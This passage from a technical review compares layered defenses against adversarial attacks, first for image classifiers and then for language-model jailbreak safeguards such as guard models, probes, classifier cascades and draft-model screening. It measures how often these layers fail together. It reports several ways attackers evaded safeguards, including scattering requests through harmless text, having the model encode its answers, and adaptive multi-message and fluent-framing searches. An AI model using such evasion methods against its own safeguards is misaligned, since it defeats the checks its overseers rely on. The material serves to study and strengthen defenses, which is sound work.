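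|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | Scores | 2 | 93% | 99% | 95% |
| NES | Scores | 18 | 99% | 83% | 81% |
| SurFree | Label | 3 | 81% | 67% | 63% |
| Boundary | Label | 14 | 98% | 90% | 89% |
| QEBA | Label | 19 | 98% | 95% | 91% |
| HopSkipJump | Label | 21 | 82% | 76% | 67% |

Combining two different detectors lowered the attacker's success by at most nine points compared with the better one alone. The attacker can treat the pair as a single system that rejects some inputs, and only needs noise large enough to get past both detectors. The defender also gets false alarms from both.

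Making Blacklight stricter didn't help much either. Raising its similarity threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 increased the share of harmless images it refused from 0.2% to 0.9%, and every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. The system could return random labels instead of refusing, to reveal less to the attacker, but Feng and colleagues point out that an attacker could recognise random answers from their distribution. A random label on an unaltered image would also give the attacker an error without any change to the image.

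Detection makes attacks more expensive. An adapted NES attack on CIFAR-10 took 1,540 queries against Blacklight, compared with about 900 against an undefended model. At commercial services' prices, the difference was less than a dollar. The largest extra cost was about 18 dollars, for HopSkipJump on ImageNet, where the attack succeeded only half the time.

Detecting an attacker who trains a substitute model is a separate problem, because that attacker can spread queries over many different images. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) reports that a detector called SEAT can force such an attacker to open as many as 65 accounts. This hinders the attacker much more when each account requires a verified identity than when an email address is enough.

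More recent work has moved away from comparing single images. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) argues that a detector that flags a query for resembling one earlier query will also flag harmless queries, and that attackers can adjust their noise to stay just outside its threshold. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) proposes also tracking how the model's output probabilities change over time. Any new detector needs to be tested against an attacker who adapts to its refusals, because Blacklight's perfect record ended when it was tested this way.

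### When a defender can rule out queries

A defender can reasonably assume that the attacker will make few queries when each failure has consequences for the attacker, as in the authentication systems that Sitawarin and colleagues have in mind. Suppose someone uses HopSkipJump to impersonate an employee at a door with face recognition. If half of the 1,063 queries land on the wrong side of the decision boundary, the door rejects the attacker more than 500 times. A lockout after five failures would end the attempt almost immediately.

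Malware detection, their other example, fits less well when the attacker can install the scanner on a private machine and query it for free, unseen. Even for a scanner that runs online, refusing suspicious queries isn't enough. Feng and colleagues attacked a malware detector that did this, and three of their six attacks succeeded on every file, taking between 615 and 985 queries on average.

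## Layering different safeguards around a language model

A jailbreak is an adversarial prompt that gets a chatbot to answer a request it was trained to refuse. Jailbreaks transfer between models much as adversarial images do. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which prompts built on two open models succeeded more than 45% of the time on GPT-4 and Claude-1 and more than 85% of the time on GPT-3.5.

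A jailbreak can be any text, so there is no perturbation budget, and there is no single correct label to check the model's answer against. Researchers instead report the attack success rate (the share of attempts that get the forbidden answer) and the false refusal rate (the share of harmless requests that go unanswered). Defenders of image classifiers combine several models that do the same job, whereas defenders of language models usually keep one model and surround it with safeguards that do different jobs. In both cases, the hope is that an attack that gets past one component will fail against another.

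### What each layer reads

In *SoK*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) sort more than 40 safeguards by when they act, how they work and how much of the conversation they examine.

| Layer | What it reads | When it acts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter | How improbable the prompt's wording is | Before the model answers | Passes any fluent text, whatever it asks for |
| Guard model | The prompt, sometimes with the response | Before or after the answer | Can misjudge a disguised request |
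| Probe | The model's internal activations | While the model answers | Needs access to the model's internals |
| Output classifier | The response, sometimes with the prompt | During or after the answer | Has to wait for the response |
| Perturbation voting | Responses to several altered copies of the prompt | After several runs | Multiplies the computation |

Some automated attacks add a string of near-random characters to a request. A likelihood filter catches these attacks because ordinary users don't write that way, but Wang and colleagues note that it does little against other attacks.

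*No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) divides guard models into services run by model providers, classifiers built on BERT (an older and much smaller kind of language model), and large language models that judge each output. A guard model's accuracy depends a good deal on the text it is given. In tests by Cai and colleagues, Llama Guard 2, a guard model from Meta, caught only 71.6% of one attack's prompts when given the prompt alone. The response often makes the harm obvious, but by then the defender has already spent compute generating it.

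A probe multiplies the model's activations by learned weights and adds up the results, much like the four-pixel toy classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates the computation this takes for a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. Each activation needs one multiplication and one addition, for a total of 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token (a word or part of a word). A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

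SmoothLLM is an example of perturbation voting. It copies the prompt several times, randomly changes some characters in each copy, collects the model's responses and sorts them into refusals and answers. It returns a response from the larger group. A string that works only with its exact characters should fail in most copies. Wang and colleagues tested SmoothLLM on Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, and it cut the success rate of an attack that optimises such strings from 13% to 2%. But the average success rate over nine attacks rose from 23.7% with no safeguard to 30.3%. The whole increase came from one attack, which spreads its request over several messages. Without that attack, the average would have fallen from 23.8% to 23.0%.

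### The veto rule

A system with layered safeguards usually refuses as soon as one layer flags the prompt or the response. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) uses this veto rule for a stack of seven layers. An attack on the stack succeeds only if every layer lets it through and the language model complies.

Image classifiers that vote have to choose one label among many, and the majority can be wrong. Safeguards only choose between allowing and blocking, and blocking is always possible, so each safeguard can have a veto. In the earlier example of three members that each failed on an independent 30% of inputs, the majority was wrong 21.6% of the time, but all three were wrong together only 2.7% of the time. Three safeguards with the same independent failure rate would therefore let through 2.7% of jailbreaks if any one of them could block.

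The veto adds up false refusals as well as detections. If each of the three layers wrongly flags an independent 1% of harmless requests, a majority vote would refuse 0.03% of them and a veto 3.0%. The false refusal rate can be much higher on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Alotaibi and Ahmed set each adjustable layer to block 1% of ordinary instructions, but the full stack refused 83% of the harmless prompts in a benchmark that pairs each harmful request with a similar harmless one.

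The 2.7% figure is also correct only if the layers fail independently. If all three miss the same jailbreaks, they are no better than one. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that most advice to stack safeguards is based on how different their mechanisms look, not on measurements of whether they fail differently.

### Combining guard models

Several research groups have tried to build differences into their safeguards. Lu and others train a mixture of defenders, in which each expert specialises in one class of attack. RigorLLM, as *X-Guard* (2025) describes it, combines a language model with a nearest-neighbour method, which judges a text by the labelled examples most similar to it. Other designs use boosting, as Zhang and colleagues do in their image ensembles. R²-Guard, which *GuardReasoner* (2025) describes as working by logical reasoning, encodes knowledge about safety in a probabilistic model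 and uses it to compute the probability that a text is unsafe.

The experts in an ensemble may not differ much. According to *ExpGuard* (2026), Aegis's developers fine-tuned both versions of their guard, Defensive and Permissive, from Llama Guard on the same dataset. Two classifiers with the same starting weights and training data will probably share many mistakes, as separately trained image networks did, even if one is stricter than the other.

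Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has published a more direct test of whether unlike detectors do better than similar ones.

### Cascades in production

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first system, which used one classifier to check the prompt and another to check the response as the model wrote it. On 5,000 real conversations, the system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, and it added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It also defended well against jailbreaks kept out of its training.

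Cunningham and colleagues then attacked their own version of this system and found it was vulnerable because each classifier lacked information that the other had. Some attackers got past the prompt classifier by scattering a request through harmless material. Others got past the response classifier by having the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only to someone who had seen the prompt. These attacks have a drawback for the attacker, since Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% under one of them and to 32.3% under another.

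The researchers replaced both classifiers with an "exchange classifier" that reads the prompt and response together. It did better than the two classifiers that each read only half of each exchange, but it used 50% more compute, so they put a smaller classifier in front of it. The small classifier checks every exchange and passes the suspicious ones on. Because it doesn't refuse anything itself, it can raise many false alarms without annoying users. It uses about a third as much compute per exchange as the large one, and it passes on about 10% of traffic. For every 100 exchanges, the first stage therefore uses about 33 units of compute and the second about 10, so the first accounts for about 77% of the total.

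In the final system, a probe on the protected model takes over the first stage. Training it takes some care, because it has to judge a response while the model is still writing it, but the training labels describe only the complete exchange. The harmless opening of a harmful response would therefore count as harmful. To avoid this, Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's scores over 16 tokens and weight each position t in the training loss by

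w_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ / τ)

where z̄_t is the averaged score and τ is 1. A position with a score of 4 gets about 55 times the weight of one with a score of 0, so training hardly penalises the probe for rating a harmless opening as harmless. In a harmless exchange, the same formula puts most of the weight on the probe's worst false alarm.

When the probe's score passes a threshold, a larger classifier scores the exchange too, and the system combines the two:

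final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

For example, if positive scores mean harmful, a probe score of 1 and a classifier score of −2 give 0.55 − 0.90 = −0.35, and the exchange goes through. Under a veto, the probe alone would have blocked it. Combining the scores keeps false refusals down, but if an attacker keeps the probe's score low, the exchange never reaches the larger classifier. The low threshold for escalation makes that harder. In a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% and the system flagged 0.05%, so the larger classifier cleared the great majority of the escalated traffic.

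Cunningham and colleagues tested the combination against its parts on about 7,000 exchanges from attackers whose work was not used in training. They set every detector to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. The probe alone did almost as well as the larger classifier, and the two together did substantially better than either. Pairing two separate classifiers, one large and one small, gave only a modest improvement and used more compute. The probe and the larger classifier also ranked the jailbreak attempts less similarly than the two separate classifiers did. The researchers tuned the weights for combining the detectors' scores on the test set, which favours the combinations, but equal weights worked nearly as well for the probe and the classifier. This is good evidence that detectors work better together when they use different information, at least against a fixed set of attacks.

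The researchers also paid people to attack each complete system. In the table, a high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Compute, relative to the first row | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.019 | 0.073% |
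| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is that the final system uses about an eighth as much compute as the cascade of two classifiers, although it refuses roughly 14 more harmless requests in every 100,000.

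The gain in robustness from the probe is much less certain. At the two-classifier cascade's rate, testers would find an average of 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and they would find one or none almost half the time by chance. The evidence that the three newer systems as a group are more robust than the first is stronger, since they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000. The tests also differed in the Claude model protected, the payments and the questions. Cunningham and colleagues think the change of model matters little, because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers.

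No paid attacker found a method that got detailed answers to all eight questions on either cascade, but expert attackers outside the paid programme did find such methods for the two-classifier cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort. About 1,700 hours of attacks on the final system revealed one vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find.

OpenAI also uses a cascade, but its first stage looks for a topic instead of an attack. A fast classifier checks whether the conversation is about biology, for example, and a second check that takes more compute runs only if it is.

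### Transfer as a warning

Transfer normally helps the attacker, but Cai and colleagues use it for defense. Their system is based on the theory that a prompt built to jailbreak a large model will often jailbreak a small one too.

1. Give the prompt to a draft model about a thousandth the size of a typical large model (125 or 135 million parameters) and collect 20 responses.
2. Have Llama Guard 2 label each response, together with the prompt, as safe or unsafe.
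3. Refuse the prompt if more than 15% of the responses are unsafe. Otherwise, send it to the large model.

This defense can work even if the attack transfers only some of the time, because ordinary prompts almost never produce an unsafe draft. If each of the 20 drafts had an independent 20% chance of being unsafe, at least four would be unsafe 59% of the time, and the system would refuse the prompt. With a 10% chance, it would refuse only 13% of the time. Refusing after a single unsafe draft would raise these figures to 99% and 88%, but Cai and colleagues found that this setting also refuses more harmless prompts as the number of drafts grows.

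With the better draft model, the system let through 32.4% fewer jailbreaks on average than Llama Guard 2 reading the prompt alone. The reduction was 57% for GCG, which optimises a string of characters, but only 7.74% for AutoDAN, which evolves readable prompts. Transfer rates explain much of this gap. Up to 88% of GCG's prompts worked on a small model, while most of the rates for AutoDAN were below 20%.

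Screening took between 0.4 and 1.4 seconds, compared with 0.3 to 0.4 for the guard that read only the prompt. Waiting for the large model's full response and then checking it took up to 334 seconds. The screen had 17.4% fewer failures than this method on average, though the results varied so much that it must have done worse in some settings. All three methods accepted about 98% of harmless prompts. The sensitivity analysis gives only 95% at a threshold of 20%, which should be more lenient than 15%, so the 98% may be a little high. The harmless prompts were also ordinary questions, which are easier to accept than harmless ones that sound dangerous.

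An attacker who knows about the screen will look for prompts that work on the large model and fail on the draft model. Cai and colleagues give a loss function for this attack but didn't run the attack. They argue that it would be difficult because the models split text into different tokens, which hinders an attacker who computes gradients for both. This argument is weaker for attackers who rewrite prompts in ordinary language, because they don't need gradients or a shared vocabulary. AutoDAN's prompts already transferred poorly, even though the attack wasn't designed to prevent transfer.

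### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

A layer can look complete when it is tested only against a fixed set of attacks. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack, the likelihood filter blocked every prompt that carried one precomputed string but none of the 100 fluent prompts from an attack designed to evade it. On the same model, a probe blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful requests and none of the adapted ones. This doesn't refute Anthropic's result, since Anthropic's probe read every layer and had far more relevant training data. The attackers also had different information, since Alotaibi and Ahmed's attack could check each candidate prompt against the probe, while Anthropic's paid attackers apparently saw only the model's responses.

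Wang and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, testing 13 versions of nine safeguards against nine attacks on each of two open models. Some attacks used fixed lists of prompts, and others adjusted their prompts during the attack. The table gives some of the success rates. GuardReasoner and WildGuard are both guard models, but GuardReasoner reasons step by step before giving a verdict, while WildGuard gives its verdict directly. Gradient Cuff checks for unusual gradients inside the protected model.

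| Safeguard | Average, Llama 3 8B | Average, Vicuna 13B | Fixed multi-message attack, Llama 3 | Adaptive multi-message attack, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7% | 64.9% | 22.7% | 91% |
| GuardReasoner, reading the prompt | 13.5% | 15.6% | 14.3% | 92% |
| GuardReasoner, reading the response too | 14.1% | 19.2% | 10.7% | 95% |
| WildGuard, reading the response too | 15.8% | 22.5% | 14.8% | 95% |
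| Gradient Cuff | 14.8% | 41.1% | 11.8% | 64% |

The response-reading version of GuardReasoner halved the fixed attack's success rate but did not reduce the adaptive attack's. The adaptive attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against 11 of the 13 versions. But LLM-Fuzzer, which adapts by repeatedly mutating single prompts, succeeded 49% of the time on the unprotected Llama 3 and 1% of the time against the prompt-reading GuardReasoner. Most of these figures come from 100 attempts each, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

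A safeguard's performance can also depend on the model it protects. Gradient Cuff was nearly as good as GuardReasoner on Llama 3 but far worse on Vicuna, an older model with weaker safety training. Wang and colleagues attribute this difference to Gradient Cuff's reliance on the protected model's internals, a limitation that probes share.

A safeguard's false refusal rate can depend on which harmless prompts are used to test it. SelfDefend, which has a second copy of a language model check each request, wrongly flagged 22.1% of a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful. On a set of everyday instructions, the highest false refusal rate of any safeguard was 8.3%.

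Wang and colleagues also rank the 13 versions by the average of five normalised scores, two for security and one each for delay, memory and false refusals. Prompt Guard, a small classifier that let through about 60% of the attack prompts, ranks first because it is fast, uses little memory and rarely blocks harmless requests. The version of GuardReasoner that reads prompts ranks last, despite having the lowest attack success rate on both models.

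## Measuring whether safeguard layers fail on different inputs

Under a veto, the value of another layer depends on how often it misses the prompts that the existing layers miss. For two layers that see the same input, the share of attacks that get past both is

p₁·p₂ + φ · √( p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂) )

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares that each layer misses alone. The failure correlation φ is 0 when the two layers' misses are unrelated and 1 when both layers miss exactly the same prompts.

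Suppose layers A and B each miss 10% of jailbreaks. The square root is then 0.09. If φ is 0, 1% of jailbreaks get past both layers. If φ is 0.6, the share is 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 6.4%, and if φ is 1, it is 10% and B adds nothing. At 0.6, B is still worth adding because it stops 36% of the jailbreaks that get past A, but a defender who multiplied the two miss rates would have expected it to stop 90%.

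A low φ is not always good news. When the layers miss different shares, φ can't reach 1. Its maximum, with p₁ as the smaller rate, is

√( p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁)) )

If layer A misses 1% of jailbreaks and layer B misses 10%, the correlation between their misses (the phi coefficient) can be at most about 0.30. At that value, B stops none of the jailbreaks that A misses.

### Why separately built parts fail together

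Engineers faced this problem decades ago when they had separate teams write several versions of the same program, so that a fault in one would not bring down the whole system. Alotaibi and Ahmed trace the main conclusion to a 2001 review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, who found that a redundant system's reliability depends more on how often its parts fail at the same time than on how reliable each part is. In 2004, Littlewood and Strigini extended the argument to security, where an attacker looks for weaknesses the parts share. Research on combining classifiers reached a similar conclusion, although Kuncheva and Whitaker showed in 2003 that measures of diversity predict an ensemble's accuracy only imperfectly.

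Building the parts separately does not make them fail separately. Eckhardt and Lee showed in 1985 that differences in difficulty between inputs are enough to make independently written programs fail together. Suppose one jailbreak in ten is hard to detect. A and B each miss 80% of the hard ones and 2.2% of the others, which averages out at 10%. On any given prompt, A's chance of missing it has nothing to do with whether B does. Yet the share that gets past both is

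0.1 × 0.8² + 0.9 × 0.022² ≈ 6.4%

This is the same result as φ = 0.6, but it doesn't require a shared mechanism. Replacing B with a different kind of detector helps only if the new detector tends to fail on different prompts.

Knight and Leveson measured the problem in real programs a year later. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that programs written by language models also tend to fail on the same inputs, and that the overlap is strongest between programs from the same model.

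### Three questions about a stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open model with weak safety training, and attacked it with 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark. Their main attack is a genetic search that places fluent framing sentences in front of a request, recombines the sentences that work best and repeats. The search has information about which safeguard it faces. They ran it three times with different random seeds against each safeguard alone, and three times against the unprotected model.

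This setup can answer three questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether an attacker who writes a new prompt for each layer can get the same harmful requests past every layer. The second is whether a single prompt gets past several layers, which is the case the formula describes. The third, which is mostly what a deployer wants to know, is how often an attacker succeeds against the assembled stack.

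Measuring shared failures by request can give a very different result from measuring them by prompt. Suppose one prompt for a request gets past the likelihood filter because it is fluent, and another gets past the guard model because it disguises the request. Each layer fails on this request, but each might block the prompt that got past the other. Alotaibi and Ahmed admit that an earlier version of their work measured shared requests while describing layers that "fail on the same inputs".

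The table gives the attack success rate for each layer alone. The third column comes from a second attack, in which a language model reads the target's reply and rewrites the prompt. The last column gives the share that went unanswered out of 100 harmless prompts written to resemble the harmful ones.

| Layer | Genetic search | Rewriting by a language model | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% |
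| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Token-anomaly statistic (flags odd-looking text without a model) | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Probe on an early layer | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Probe on a middle layer | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| System prompt that encourages refusal | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Perturbation voting | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% | 26% |

### Whether the same requests get past each layer

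Among the 15 pairs of layers that don't include the guard model, φ ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. These values don't by themselves show that the layers share many weaknesses. Two runs of the same attack against the model with no safeguard layers also succeeded on many of the same requests, with an average φ of 0.620.

Five of the 15 pairs scored above this baseline, by at most 0.026. The three estimates behind the baseline ranged from 0.564 to 0.658, and the typical 95% interval for a single pair was 0.343 wide. The experiment therefore can't distinguish any pair of safeguards from no safeguards. The layers are not independent, since they plainly fail on many of the same requests, but we can't tell from these results whether the overlap comes from the particular mechanisms in a pair.

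Difficulty explains most of the correlation between the layers' failures. When the researchers adjusted for how often each request succeeded against the unprotected model, the average φ for the 15 pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171. The two probes were the pair most likely to share a mechanism, because they read the same model at different depths and learned from the same examples. They had the highest φ of any pair, but it was only 0.026 above the baseline.

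Pairs that include the guard model had φ between 0.01 and 0.11, but a φ this low does not necessarily mean that the layers fail on different inputs. The guard missed only 3% of requests and the likelihood filter missed 72%, so the largest φ that pair could have is about 0.11. Their φ was 0.110, because the filter let through essentially every request that the guard missed.

### Whether one prompt gets past several layers

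The researchers then tested every layer on all 800 final prompts from the searches in one run. Neither the likelihood filter nor the early-layer probe blocked any of them, so both counted as failing whenever Vicuna gave a harmful answer. This gave the pair a φ of 1.000, which would normally mean that two detectors share every blind spot.

Four of the seven layers let the model's own answer through on at least 770 of the 800 prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed noticed this because they had also scored the unprotected model on the same prompts, and its results were almost perfectly correlated with those of the four layers. Without that comparison, φ would have reflected how leniently the researchers had set the layers' thresholds rather than how the layers work.

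A high block rate can also mislead. When the researchers repeated the test on Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses harmful requests much more readily, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts. But its failures correlated with the unprotected model's at φ = 0.965, so most of the prompts it blocked would not have worked anyway.

### Attacking the assembled stack

For each combination, the researchers attacked all the layers together. They compared the result with the share of requests that had got past every layer when each was attacked separately, which is the estimate a defender could make without attacking the whole combination.

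| Layers on Vicuna | Success against the assembled layers | Estimate from separate attacks | Success against the best single layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six, without the guard model | 57% | 47% | 65% |
| Likelihood filter and token-anomaly statistic | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Both probes | 75% | 67% | 73% |
| Middle-layer probe and system prompt | 76% | 67% | 73% |
| Token-anomaly statistic and perturbation voting | 66% | 59% | 65% |

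None of the four pairs did better than its stronger layer alone. Together, the six layers without the guard model did somewhat better than the best of them alone, but they still let through more than half of the attacks. Multiplying the six separate attack success rates would have predicted about 14%. That prediction also counts the model's own refusals six times, because each rate includes them.

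Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between the second and third columns to interactions between layers. Chance in the attack could explain much of it. A single run against the unprotected model succeeds on 74% of requests, and two runs agree at φ = 0.620, so by the formula both runs succeed on only

0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 67%

That is 7 points lower with no layers present, and the gaps for the four pairs were 7 to 9 points. Requiring six separate searches to succeed on the same request would lower the estimate further. Either way, an estimate built from separate attacks makes the stack look stronger than it is.

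Chance can't explain the false refusals, because harmless prompts involve no search. Tested one at a time, the layers refused 60 of the 100 harmless prompts between them. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that no layer had refused alone. This is probably because two layers change what the model reads or generates instead of only blocking it, so the other layers process different text. The stack also refused 398 of a second set of 400 harmless prompts that sound harmful.

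The guard model alone let through 3.0% of attacks and refused 26% of the matched harmless prompts. Adding the other six layers lowered attack success to 2.3%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, and more than tripled the false refusals.

### A different attack and a different model

The guard model's advantage depended on the attack. It detected the framing sentences that the genetic search recombines and held that attack's success rate to 3%. When a language model rewrote the request itself to sound harmless, the success rate was 19%, compared with 22% without a safeguard. A larger budget can't explain the higher rate, because the rewriting attack used a median of 24 candidate prompts per request and the genetic search used 720.

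By contrast, the system prompt that encourages refusal made no difference against the genetic search but cut the rewriting attack's success rate to 7%, the lowest of any layer. A defender who tested only one attack would have kept the wrong layer for the other. The conclusion about pairs still held under the rewriting attack, where the baseline was 0.296 and no pair exceeded it by more than 0.030.

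The Llama-2 results were much less informative. The genetic search succeeded on only about 15% of requests, and the three baseline estimates ranged from 0.171 to 0.504, too widely to compare with any pair. Without the guard model, six layers let through 6.3% of attacks, compared with 5.3% for the best of them alone and 1.3% predicted from separate attacks. The full stack stopped all 300 attempts but also refused all 500 harmless prompts. Unprotected Llama-2 refused half of the matched set and 88% of the other set. Perturbation voting, which had reduced attack success on Vicuna when both systems faced identical prompts, gave no measurable protection on Llama-2.

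The experiment comes from one preprint and covers only single-message jailbreaks against two 7-billion-parameter models released in 2023. An automatic grader decided which attacks had succeeded, and one human annotator, also a researcher on the study, checked 618 of its decisions. The annotator counted 494 successes and the grader 402. The sample consisted mostly of the hardest cases, so this gap is less serious than it sounds. When the researchers substituted the annotator's labels, the baseline moved to 0.594, and no pair without the guard model exceeded it.

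A more basic problem is that φ can't be estimated without failures. Anthropic's testers found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 queries to its final system, which is too few to estimate a correlation. Alotaibi and Ahmed acknowledge that their method works only where safeguards are weak, and they don't have a solution. Their results are good evidence that defenders should test attacks on the assembled stack, but weak evidence about how much the layers' failures overlap in a well-funded production system.

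### How often language models make the same mistakes

Many safeguards are language models themselves, so it matters how often different models err together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

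Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent judges that would give the same amount of information is

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) · φ̄)

where k is the number of judges and φ̄ is the average φ over all pairs. With nine judges and φ̄ = 0.391, the result is 2.2. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong together on 5.1% of the items, and when all nine agreed they were right only 90.9% of the time. The panel was no better than its best member.

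A panel can still be useful when it has few effective votes. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports that 21 judge configurations labelling product data provided only 2.6 effective votes, but the panel beat every individual judge.

Newer models still make many of the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. The three were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, which made them equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. On a dataset of safety preferences, accuracy fell to 71% and the correlation was 0.60. *FinGREAT* (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra on classifying 483 passages from financial documents. Each made 35 errors, and they shared 27 of them. If the errors had been unrelated, they would have shared two or three.

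Using models from different companies may not help much. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between frontier models from different companies and 0.40 between three Gemini models, but *SynthAVE* reports correlations of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. The correlation between frontier and small open models was much lower, at 0.07. Adding five small models to six frontier ones doubled the number of effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed panel's majority vote was less accurate than that of GPT, Claude and Grok alone (91.5% against 93.3%). The small models made different mistakes partly because they made many more mistakes overall.

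These studies measure voting on ordinary questions, whereas any one safeguard layer can block an input, and safeguards face people trying to get past them. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Chenglin Yang, 2026) is the closest test of layers. It covers gates that check an AI agent's actions, such as deleting a database, before the agent takes them. One gate is a set of 174 text patterns, and the others are language models acting as judges. The test used 560 actions that a gate should block.

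| Pair of gates | Missed by each alone | Missed by both | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 5.2% | 1.1% |
| Text patterns and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.3% | 1.4% |

The φ between the two judges is about 0.43, and pairing judges from different companies made little difference. The text patterns seem to fail on different actions from the judges, which fits the argument for layering different kinds of safeguards.

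A layer that differs from the others may still add little protection. The patterns missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a collection they weren't written for, and a gate that misses so many is of little use even if it is different. Extra patterns for cloud services lowered the patterns' own miss rate from 13.4% to 10.0% but caught nothing that a stack of three judges had missed. On another team's collection, the pairs of patterns and judges were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. Nobody attacked the gates, and an attacker who knows the 174 patterns can write an action that matches none of them. The token-anomaly statistic in Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack was also unlike the other layers, but on Vicuna it blocked only 7 of the 800 shared prompts. On Llama-2 it blocked 295 of 800, including some that would have succeeded, so a layer's contribution also depends on the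 model it protects.

### Steps for a team measuring its own layers

1. **Check that there is something to measure.** Attack the model without safeguards and send it harmless prompts. If the attack almost never works, or the model refuses most of the harmless prompts, the results will say little about the layers. Use a stronger attack or a less guarded test model.
2. **Measure the baseline.** Run the attack on the unprotected model at least three times with different random seeds, and work out φ between the runs. Two runs are too few. After two runs on Llama-2, Alotaibi and Ahmed had a baseline of 0.504 that no pair exceeded, and the third run overturned both findings. Grade some responses twice as well, to see how much disagreement comes from the grader.
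3. **Fix the definitions in advance.** Decide whether sending a case to a human reviewer counts as a catch. Yang found that this choice alone reversed five conclusions. Record which model version answers each call, too. In that test, the provider served a different version from the one requested in 50 of one judge's 112 batches.
4. **Give every layer the same prompts.** Collect the prompts that the attack produced against each layer and against the unprotected model, then run all of them through every layer. Include a column for no safeguard, which exposes layers that do nothing.
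5. **Compute φ and its maximum for each pair.** Use enough prompts for shared misses to appear. If two layers each miss 1%, a test with 1,000 harmful prompts should find about six shared misses at φ = 0.6 and probably none at φ = 0. Then check how much of φ remains after adjusting for how often each request succeeds without safeguards.
6. **Attack the assembled stack in its deployed order.** Use at least two attacks that work in different ways, and let both adapt to the safeguards. Compare the result with the best single layer, since beating an unprotected model is easy.
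7. **Count the refusals of the whole stack.** Send it everyday requests and harmless requests that sound dangerous. Adding up each layer's own refusals would have missed 23 of the 83 in Alotaibi and Ahmed's test.
8. **Remove one layer at a time and attack again.** A layer earns its place if removing it lets more attacks through than the spread between repeated runs would explain. Repeat the test whenever the model, a threshold or the known attacks change, because all three affected the results above.
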